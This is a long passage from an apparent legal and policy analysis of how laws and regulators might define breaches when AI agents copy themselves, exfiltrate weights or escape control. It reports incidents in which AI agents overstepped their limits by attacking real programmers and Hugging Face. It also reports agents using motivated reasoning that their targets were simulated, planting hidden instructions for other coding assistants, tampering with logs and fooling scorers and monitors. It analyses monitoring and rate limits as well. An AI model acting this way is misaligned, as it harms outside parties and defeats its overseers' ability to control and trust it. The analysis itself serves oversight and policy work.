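Most of these are outward facts, like those in the weapons treaties. They would clear almost any company that sells a general-purpose agent, because nearly all of its customers do ordinary work with it, even if the company is sure a few don't. They would rightly count against someone who trained a model to break into servers and sold it on a criminal forum. But section 3A applies only to what a *person* makes, supplies or obtains, so it doesn't cover an agent that breaks in when nobody wanted it to.

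### The argument for judging the agent

To cover that case, an intent test has to apply to the agent. The argument for one has three premises:

1. Agents have purposes in a sense that law can use.
2. Investigators can read those purposes in an agent's reasoning record, the text that many models write as they work through a task.
3. The reading is reliable enough to settle whether the agent crossed a line.

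Drawing a line by intent assumes that agents can have purposes, which can be defended without claiming that they are conscious. Courts have attributed intent to companies for more than a century. They base a company's intent on that of its employees, however, and when an agent acts on its own, there is no human whose intent can be attributed to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to say a system has a goal when doing so predicts its behaviour well. A practical test is to block one route to a result and see whether the agent finds another. Unlike a court trying a person, investigators can also return an agent to the moment before the act, change one fact and run it again 25 times.

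An agent's purpose is unlikely to show whether it was escaping or making a backup. Most agents in the incidents so far were trying to finish their task, and an agent making a backup has the same purpose. Lawyers would answer that people also intend the means they choose, so a man who robs a bank to pay his rent intends the robbery. By the same logic, an agent that sends weights to an outside account to finish a job intends to send them there. That seems right, but agents intend almost every transfer they make, so whether a transfer was wrong still depends on whether anyone had allowed it.

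A drafter could avoid this by asking whether the agent knew that it was hurting an outsider or that nobody had given permission. This version has been tested in practice.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. The agent was supposed to attack a simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

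The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. The agent submitted a harmful change to a real programmer's project, created several fake accounts to pressure the programmer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Nobody was harmed. In its first report, which Simon Willison quoted on his blog, AISI was uncertain how far Mythos 5 had recognised that its targets, which it called "personas" during the run, were real people.

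AISI then tried to find out. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the results, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

Agents on long jobs periodically replace their full history with a summary to save space. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful code and added facts indicating that the programmer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue, with another AI model inventing the responses to its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. They did this 25 times with no added facts, 25 times with two, and so on up to 16. At the same point in the task, they also asked the agent directly about its target.

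With all 16 facts in the summary, Mythos 5 continued to attack, or at least prepare an attack, in every run. But once about four facts had been added, it answered the questions more often than not by saying that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and attacks fell to 3 of 25 runs. The remaining attacks are worrying, but the order reduced attacks far more than the facts did. Operators who want to restrain an agent may do better to forbid an action than to explain whom it would hurt. This order was in a summary, and agents may give more weight to one that comes directly from the operator.

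It is hard to say what Mythos 5 "knew" in these runs. The law assumes that the person who acts is the person who knows, and can draw on that knowledge when acting. A model can give the right answer when asked but never raise the question while it is working. The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the programmer was real, only three of the six showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the programmer simulated as the task went on. A prosecutor could therefore reach a different conclusion about the model's state of mind by rewording the question or asking it later in the task.

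### Excuses in the reasoning record

The models' recorded reasoning during the attacks is not much better as evidence of intent. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The records of the other runs show no awareness of a risk, so they can't establish even recklessness.

Where Mythos 5 did argue that its target was simulated, the arguments were often bad. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid, based on the answers models gave when asked whether the programmer was real. Some of the ones Mythos 5 used were:

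- The project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so its owner must be an AI planted for the exercise. This was in 90% of the answers, although many human programmers keep such a file.
- The exercise had to be solvable, and this was the only way in, so the target must be part of the exercise. That assumes what it is supposed to prove.
- The clock showed 2026, so the world must be artificial. It was 2026.

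Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the agent continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards a model for reaching whatever conclusion lets it finish the task, though they admit that the evidence for this is indirect. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that Anthropic similarly blamed biased reasoning and recklessness for another attack, in which Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library of Python software.

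The most serious problem for an intent test is an agent that sincerely believes its target is fake. If that belief counts as a defence, the agents with the most convincing excuses cross no red line, and developers have less reason to train the excuses out. The excuses also mislead software that monitors the agents' reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

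An intent test would also make agents hard to examine. In 89% of its runs in a later set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses to its commands were made up. Since there was nobody real to harm, a strict intent test would excuse everything it did, and testers would not learn whether it would behave the same way with a real target. AISI's researchers recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

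One fix is to accept a mistaken belief only if it was reasonable given what the agent had seen. In the misconfigured hacking exercises covered in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the Claude models that their targets were simulated, so the models had some grounds for believing it, at least at first. Mythos 5 had much weaker grounds in AISI's exercise. But judging whether a belief was reasonable means looking at the evidence the agent had, so the test no longer depends on working out what the agent actually believed.

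Reasoning records are still useful for diagnosing problems in a model. In those later simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises, recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at why the models did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back otherwise |
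|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it couldn't see how to succeed. A more capable model with the same habits might do a lot more damage. The newer Claude models' good scores are also uncertain, because those models were much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment.

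### If a human had done it

California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, addresses this kind of conduct without requiring a judgment about what an AI intends. The law, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human supervision. It also covers unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

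Substituting a human for the agent doesn't remove the question of intent entirely. Taking something is theft only if the taker means to deprive the owner of it, and a person who honestly thinks a file is theirs isn't a thief. So a court has to imagine a human doing what the agent did, then decide what that human was thinking. If the imagined human shares the agent's belief that everything is a simulation, that belief can again excuse the act. It would be more sensible to imagine an ordinary person with the same information, but the law doesn't specify this. Cyberattacks avoid the problem because the law lists them without the comparison to a human, though it doesn't define them.

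The clause is also only part of the definition of "catastrophic risk", so it doesn't itself prohibit anything. The definition covers only foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". An agent inside the company could arguably be an internal party. But the theft of a model's weights is reportable in its own right only if somebody dies or is hurt as a result. If an agent copied the weights to a stranger's account and nobody used the copy, the developer might not have to report anything.

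### The case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* hardly discusses the agents' intent. It calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had got out, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

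The suit relies on two general statutes that are much older than AI agents. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other allows the state to act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, surrender any profits from them, and pay penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses the company of misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had disclosed only 27 such incidents.

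OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Its spokesperson said the company had since published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. At his press conference, Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to the Wall Street Journal story *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

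No court has yet ruled on any of this. OpenAI's reply has some merit as a complaint about fairness, but it doesn't help much on foreseeability, because if every lab has seen agents do this, OpenAI could have expected it. American courts also don't treat common practice as a complete defence to negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

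California's argument is close to negligence, although the state did not plead it. Florida pleaded both negligence and strict liability, which requires no fault, in a June 2026 suit about the harms of ChatGPT (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct. In both cases, the relevant mental states are those of people and companies.

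### How developer negligence works

The judge in the tugboat case, Learned Hand, later put the test for negligence into a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that blocking transfers to unknown accounts costs a developer $200,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of losing its weights from 1% to 0.1%. If the loss would be $1 billion, the block saves 0.009 × $1 billion = $9 million a year on average. A developer that doesn't bother with it is negligent by a wide margin.

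The formula does not depend on what the agent wanted or believed, so no record of the agent's reasoning can defeat it. It relies on evidence that courts already handle, such as earlier warnings, internal policies and what a fix would have cost. It also puts pressure on the party that can change the design.

But negligence is a balancing test, and supporters of red lines want prohibitions that don't depend on one. If the precaution had cost $20 million, leaving it out would not have been negligent under the formula, even though the weights would be just as hard to recover. Nobody has a good figure for *L* when the loss might be a model that no one can switch off. A finding of negligence also usually comes years later. It is useful for deciding who pays, but an agent about to copy a file can't consult it.

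### The helper and the outside copy

The versions of intent give different answers for the same two acts.

| Version of intent | Helper case | Outside-copy case |
|---|---|---|
| User's purpose | Innocent: the operator only wanted the work done | A breach only if a person ordered the theft |
| Agent's purpose | Innocent: it wanted to finish its work | A breach if it wanted to escape, not if it was trying to help |
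| Agent's knowledge | It knew nobody had approved a helper, but perhaps not that anyone would mind | A breach unless someone had deceived it about the address |
| Purpose judged by type, quantity and place | Innocent: one helper fits the workload | A breach: no legitimate work explains the location |
| Conduct that would be a crime by a human | Probably none, since the operator had given it the account | Probably theft of a trade secret |
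| Developer's or operator's negligence | Hard to show, because little harm is likely | A breach if a cheap block would have stopped it |

Almost every version of an intent-based line permits the helper agent, and that seems right when there is only one helper and it runs on an account the operator controls. But none addresses the operator's complaint that it didn't know about the second agent, because an agent may have good intentions when it creates another and still not tell the operator.

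For the outside copy, tests of the user's or the agent's purpose depend on facts that are easy to hide or fake. Testing the user's purpose works for the bribed engineer. Criminal law would charge the engineer and treat the agent as an innocent instrument, like a postman who delivers a bomb. If the agent acted alone, there is no guilty user to find. Testing the agent's purpose would separate an agent that fled from one that was trying to be useful, although the developer has lost control of its weights in both cases. Judging by type, quantity and place works better because an investigator can apply it to the account where the weights ended up. It also gives nearly the same answer as the authorisation test, since a legitimate reason for the weights to be somewhere usually means that the developer agreed to it.

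Intent still matters after a breach. The bribed engineer should face prosecution, and a developer that ignored repeated warnings should face a heavier penalty than one that designed carefully and had bad luck. An agent that copied the weights to avoid a shutdown needs different retraining from one that misread an address. The agent's reasoning record, though flawed, may be the only clue to which of these happened.

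## Lines drawn by scale of activity or harm

A line drawn by scale requires no evidence about anyone's state of mind. It could forbid an agent from making more than a certain number of copies, or treat copying as a breach only once it has caused a certain amount of damage.

An activity threshold is based on how many copies an agent started, how much computing power or money it used, or how long the copies ran. A harm threshold is based on what happened to people and property afterwards. A large amount of activity may cause no harm, as with two thousand copies of a translation service, and a single stolen copy of a model might help somebody kill hundreds of people.

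### How the chemical treaty sets its numbers

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats quantity as evidence of purpose. It also uses quantity to decide which sites must declare what they make and which of those sites get routine inspections. The main yearly thresholds are below.

| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (nerve agents such as sarin), made for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g |
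| BZ, an incapacitating drug in Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Ingredients for weapons in Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 (phosgene and other bulk industrial chemicals) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The most dangerous chemicals have the lowest thresholds. A factory may legally exceed a threshold but has to declare it. For example, one that makes 40 tonnes of phosgene for plastics files a declaration and continues production.

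Limits on AI could vary in the same way. An operator might reasonably run hundreds of copies of a customer-service agent on its own machines, but even one copy of unreleased weights outside the developer's control is too many.

The effect of a threshold also depends on the unit that officials count. The treaty's declaration thresholds for Schedules 2 and 3 apply to each plant. Under a literal reading, a company could make 25 tonnes of phosgene at each of four plants, 100 tonnes in all, without passing the 30-tonne threshold at any of them.

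### Splitting an order

American export rules deal with this problem directly. An exemption for low-value shipments lets exporters send some listed goods to many countries without a licence, provided that the goods of one type in an order are worth no more than a set amount. The obvious trick is to divide a large order into small ones, so the rules add three safeguards:

- An exporter may not present one large order as several small ones.
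- Buyers and sellers may not arrange their orders to fit under the limit.
- In any calendar year, an exporter may send the same recipient goods of one type worth at most twelve times the limit.

Suppose the limit is $5,000. An exporter that sent a genuine $5,000 order every week would ship $260,000 of goods a year, but the third safeguard stops it at $60,000. Officials can enforce that safeguard just by adding up invoices, while to enforce the first two they have to show that separate orders were really one order, or that somebody arranged them to avoid the limit.

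Companies that make synthetic DNA face a similar problem in deciding how short a sequence to screen. In voluntary guidance issued in 2023, the US health department asked them to check their customers and to compare orders with the genes of dangerous microbes and toxins. It set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA), falling to 50 from October 2026. A 2024 White House framework tied federal research money to similar screening, but the May 2025 executive order on biological research required officials to revise or replace the framework.

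A lower minimum makes it harder to hide a dangerous sequence in short pieces, but short pieces also match harmless genes more often, so companies have more false alarms to investigate. No minimum helps much if a customer splits an order among several companies, because each company sees only its own part. Biosecurity experts have therefore proposed ways for companies to compare orders without revealing their customers' secrets.

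### Counting the split work

A limit on each agent can fail when work is split among many agents, just as a limit on order size can fail when a large order is split into smaller ones. Suppose a model's weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and the operator lets each agent send out 10 gigabytes a day. If 400 agents each send a different 2.5 gigabytes of the weights to a contractor, the contractor gets the whole model, though each agent has used only a quarter of its daily allowance.

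A ban on deliberate splitting would not help if no agent knew what the others were doing. A yearly cap on each recipient works better. With a cap of 120 gigabytes, twelve times the daily allowance, the contractor's folder would stop accepting data after the 48th piece. But if the pieces were split evenly among ten contractors, each would receive only 100 gigabytes and stay under the cap.

The scale of data transfers is most reliably measured at the source. In May 2025, Anthropic said that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. This approach relies on the weights being much larger than the model's ordinary output. A page of text takes up a few kilobytes, so a model can answer a huge number of questions without sending out much data. If the limit were 50 gigabytes a day, copying a 1,000-gigabyte model would take 20 days, no matter how many agents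 shared the work or where they sent the pieces.

The limit would also delay the engineer's backup by 20 days, unless somebody authorised an exception. It gives people more time to notice a leak, but a slow leak that nobody notices still produces a complete copy.

### How quickly copies pass a limit

Limits on the number of running copies have a different problem, because copies can make copies. Suppose an agent makes one copy of itself every three hours, and every copy does the same. After *t* hours the number of agents is

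*n* = 2^(*t*/3)

If the number of agents doubles every three hours, one agent becomes 256 in a day. The count passes a limit of 100 at hour 21, when it goes from 64 to 128. Raising the limit to 1,000 gives the operator only nine more hours, because there are 1,024 agents at hour 30. If an alarm goes off at hour 21 and an engineer responds six hours later, the engineer has 512 agents to deal with.

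Three hours isn't an extreme assumption, since each hop in the Palisade demonstration took about 54 minutes on average. But in practice, growth would slow as the agents ran out of easy targets.

A limit on each agent would miss this growth. In the first day, the original agent makes eight copies and every later agent makes fewer, so none of them breaks a rule of "no more than ten copies per agent", yet the day ends with 256 agents. The limit has to cover an agent together with all its descendants, so somebody has to record which agent made each copy.

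A limit on running time also won't stop runaway copying by itself unless it is very short. If every copy shuts down after 24 hours, each one still has time to make about eight others, so the population keeps growing. For the population to shrink, the limit would have to be under three hours, so that the average copy expires before replacing itself. Longer limits are still useful for clearing up forgotten servers.

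A spending limit works better here, because the whole family shares one budget. If each copy runs on a rented server that costs $10 an hour, the bill for the first 15 hours is

$10 × 3 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) = $930

By then there are 32 agents, which together cost $320 an hour, and a $1,000 budget runs out about 13 minutes later. The cloud provider can enforce the budget by refusing the next charge. Large providers already cap the number of servers a new account can rent, and customers who need more have to ask. Neither limit restrains an agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them, or one that can open a new account whenever the old one reaches its limit.

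An activity threshold can contain fast copying if software enforces it immediately and counts the whole group of copies, but it doesn't separate legitimate copies from illegitimate ones. A shop may need 300 copies of its agent on the busiest day of the year, while an agent whose operator has forbidden it to copy itself breaks the rules with the first copy.

### What California counts as an incident

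Legislators have mostly preferred to measure harm. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or exfiltrates them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
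3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" doesn't count.

The second item uses the law's threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. It covers unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that evade control. The first and third items require only one injured person, and the fourth requires no harm.

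The bill was broader before its last round of amendments. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes that had addressed opponents' concerns. One narrowed some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". Others cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

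Under the bill, developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to a floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025), three business groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. Anthropic supported the bill.

The injury requirement also means that a developer may not have to report stolen weights until long after the theft. Suppose a stranger who received them uses the model a year later to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The developer has to report the theft only after the death, when it may have no way of finding out that its model was involved.

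### Whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, KQED wrote that SB 53 did not require the company to report the attack, because the incident had not killed or injured anyone or caused a catastrophe, and because the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running".

The first reason holds for three of the four items. The agents took private code and data rather than the weights of a frontier model, so the first item doesn't apply. An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion, so the second doesn't apply. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, so the third doesn't apply.

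The second reason doesn't fit the text of SB 53, which has no general exclusion for safety evaluations. The only exclusion, in the fourth item, covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking.

Only the fourth item might still apply. The agents tried to fool what they believed was OpenAI's automated scorer, and some tampered with the records of their own commands. A regulator could treat these acts as deceptive techniques for subverting the developer's monitoring, and could argue that hundreds of agents joining an unplanned attack demonstrates a higher catastrophic risk.

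OpenAI could reasonably reply that the agents were mainly trying to get credit for a test, that the altered records appeared to be small experiments, and that the agents seldom reasoned about deceiving people. It could add that "materially increased" is a vague standard. The better reading is that the attack was arguably reportable under one of the four items, and that the company could in good faith decide not to report it.

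A report would have gone to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The state exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, so officials had some information.

The law is clearer about lesser incidents. Unless somebody was hurt, the third item didn't require OpenAI to report any of the 80 or more losses of control that California alleges.

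### Earlier triggers

An earlier text of the RAISE Act on the New York State Senate site defined safety incidents to include the theft or "escape" of a frontier model's weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but the harm itself didn't have to happen. The Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified as a safety incident under this definition.

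Governor Kathy Hochul wanted language closer to California's, and the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's four items almost word for word, including the requirement of death or injury. Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

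New York legislators did win a shorter deadline, and developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they know enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. California's law requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). New York also allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and lets regulators write detailed rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). But a faster report doesn't help if the event isn't reportable, and both states have the same gap for stolen weights.

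Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be a death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this wider range of harms with American bills, all of which define catastrophic risk by high casualties or large dollar losses.

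The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for most other harms. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt, and the code's examples include cyberattacks and a model's exfiltration of its own weights. OpenAI signed the code, and the Hugging Face attack appears to fall under the five-day deadline.

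Two bills in the US House of Representatives would also drop the requirement of injury. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes California's four items but omits the words about death or injury from the first and third. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, this means that any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox would trigger a federal report within 72 hours. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* goes further by covering behaviour suggesting that a model is "autonomously attempting" to exfiltrate weights without authorisation outside a testing environment, so a failed attempt would count.

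| Text | Status in December 2026 | Is exfiltration of weights reportable if nobody is hurt? | Is loss of control? | Time to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | No | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No | No | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Yes | Only if it leads to a listed result, such as a cyberattack | 5 days for weights and cyberattacks |
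| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Company proposal | Yes | No | 15 days |

The last row comes from Anthropic (2026), which recommended counting any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights but kept California's requirement of injury for loss of control. Treating the two differently is hard to justify. If an agent copies a public model's weights to a hundred strangers' servers and nobody can shut the copies down, no secret has leaked, but control is lost as completely as it would be with a secret model.

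### The draft federal bill

In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. Its best-known provision would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

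Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains.

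The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the threshold an "absurdly high bar" and argued that passing the bill would leave people less safe than doing nothing, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026). Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording came straight from California law and that the government would keep its other tools. He accepted that it might be time to reconsider the thresholds.

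Cimino is right about where the numbers came from, but the draft uses them differently. In SB 53, they mainly determine which risks a developer must plan for and disclose, so high numbers spare developers paperwork on minor risks. In the draft, they determine when the government may act, so it cannot issue a blocking order for anything below them.

The word "imminent" also matters more than the numbers. Anthropic's June framework mentioned imminent risk as a reason to let an agency act provisionally, before a court had ruled. The October draft allows a model to be blocked only if the risk is imminent.

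There is a reasonable case for some limit of this kind, partly because a broad power to stop any model that worries an official could become a political weapon. After the Commerce Department's June order, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge involved. The draft's test concerns a risk, so the government wouldn't have to wait for 50 people to die before acting.

But the draft would do little about escaped copies. A blocking order binds a company, and no company controls a copy on a stranger's server. The order would have to come before the escape, when it is hardest to prove that mass casualties are imminent. Politico noted that none of the agent attacks companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 appears to have come near the threshold. The draft would also override some state rules on incident reporting, so the federal definition that replaced them would determine how much people learned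 about smaller escapes.

### Waiting for someone to be hurt

The best argument for harm thresholds is that people can usually agree on whether they have been met. An inspector who knows that someone died doesn't have to work out whether the instruction "keep the service running" gave an agent permission to copy itself. Harm thresholds also leave ordinary work unrestricted, since agents make backups, add servers and start helpers all day, and almost none of this hurts anyone.

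A small office could read all the reports even if every escape counted. At OpenAI, 80 losses of control would have meant 80 reports, and if five companies each had as many, a regulator would have received about 400. Regulators could still be overloaded, because the LessWrong post points out that it is essentially impossible to make a networked environment truly secure, and some escapes will be trivial.

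A threshold based on harm is also less certain than it looks. People may agree that someone died but dispute the cause, and the first item in SB 53 covers only a theft that "results in" the death. Damage is even harder to measure. The rule that the harm must arise from a "single incident" also raises the problem of split orders again. If 100 runaway copies each do $20 million of damage to a different company, the total is $2 billion, but a court could treat the attacks as one catastrophe or as 100 smaller incidents.

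The more basic objection to drawing the line at harm is that harm comes too late. Model weights may be unrecoverable within minutes of being stolen, and any injuries come later. Harm also depends heavily on luck. If two developers left the same security hole and lost the same weights, only the one whose thief hurt somebody would have an incident to report.

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify accident investigators of a flight-control failure or an in-flight fire, even if no one is hurt. These events are rare and easy to recognise, and they often come before something worse. The same is true of the exfiltration of unreleased model weights.

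OpenAI has come round to a similar view. In August 2026, a year after lobbying against SB 53, it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for events such as breaking into computer systems, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay. Darren Kimura, who runs a firm that sells AI control systems, warned that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the same safeguards and that this would protect OpenAI from competition, but he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary.

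Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues on the LawAI site that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government needs mandatory reporting and the power to investigate. Early reporting would burden a company much less than an early ban, because reporting a harmless escape takes a few hours of staff time. A legislature can therefore set a low threshold for reports and a higher one for shutting a model down, and it would be a mistake to use the higher one for both.

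### Scaling, split work and the outside copy

In the scaling case, a global limit would be either too low for a large website or too high for a small one. A limit that the operator sets for each service works better. If the operator allows thirty extra copies, the agent can start its twenty, and software can refuse the thirty-first. A harm threshold also permits the scaling, but it would permit 2,000 copies that the operator had forbidden, as long as nobody got hurt.

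An activity threshold catches the split-work case only if someone adds up what all the agents did. The most reliable way is to measure how much data leaves the storage holding the weights, because that doesn't require working out which agents were cooperating. A harm threshold doesn't need this total, but it applies only after the contractor's copy has hurt someone.

Both thresholds can miss a copy of unreleased weights outside the places the developer has approved, because it is a single copy and may do no visible damage for months. Any limit above zero copies would allow it, and SB 53's first item wouldn't require a report unless someone was hurt. The workable limit is therefore zero such copies, which is the same as the authorisation rule.

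## How a breach would be detected and proved

To enforce a limit of zero outside copies, somebody has to notice even a single copy, then convince a regulator or a court that nobody entitled to approve it had done so. Most of the evidence belongs to companies that would be in trouble if it came out.

| Criterion | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Logs of the agent's commands | The operator, and sometimes the developer |
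| Technical features | Training records and test results | The developer, though anyone can test a public model |
| End user | Account and payment records | The cloud provider and the operator |
| Expected result | Reviews and rehearsals from before deployment | The operator and the developer |
| Authorisation | Approvals, permissions and lists of approved destinations | The operator and the developer, plus the owner of the destination machine |
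| Intent | The agent's reasoning record | Whoever runs the model, often the developer |
| Scale | Counts of copies, data transfers and bills | The operator and the cloud provider |
| Harm | Damaged systems, losses and injuries | The victim |

Of the people in the table, only victims nearly always have a reason to report what they know. In July 2026, at least a week passed between the agents' first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. If an agent copies unreleased weights to a stranger's account, the developer may be the only victim, and it may not notice because it still has the original file.

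### Ten breaches in ten million runs

Developers and cloud providers could use software to watch for bad copies. But bad copies are so rare among ordinary ones that even very accurate software would struggle. The following figures are invented. Suppose agents carry out 10 million runs a day that copy model files, and 10 of those runs are breaches. A monitor catches 99% of the breaches and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent runs. On an average day it raises:

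- 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alarms
- 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check each one, checking them all takes nearly 1,700 hours a day, full-time work for about 210 people.

Now suppose all but 10,000 of the day's runs copy files to destinations on an approved register. If the monitor checks only the remaining 10,000, and they include all 10 breaches, it still raises 9.9 true alarms but only about 10 false ones (0.001 × 9,990). About half the alarms are real, and one person can check them all in a morning.

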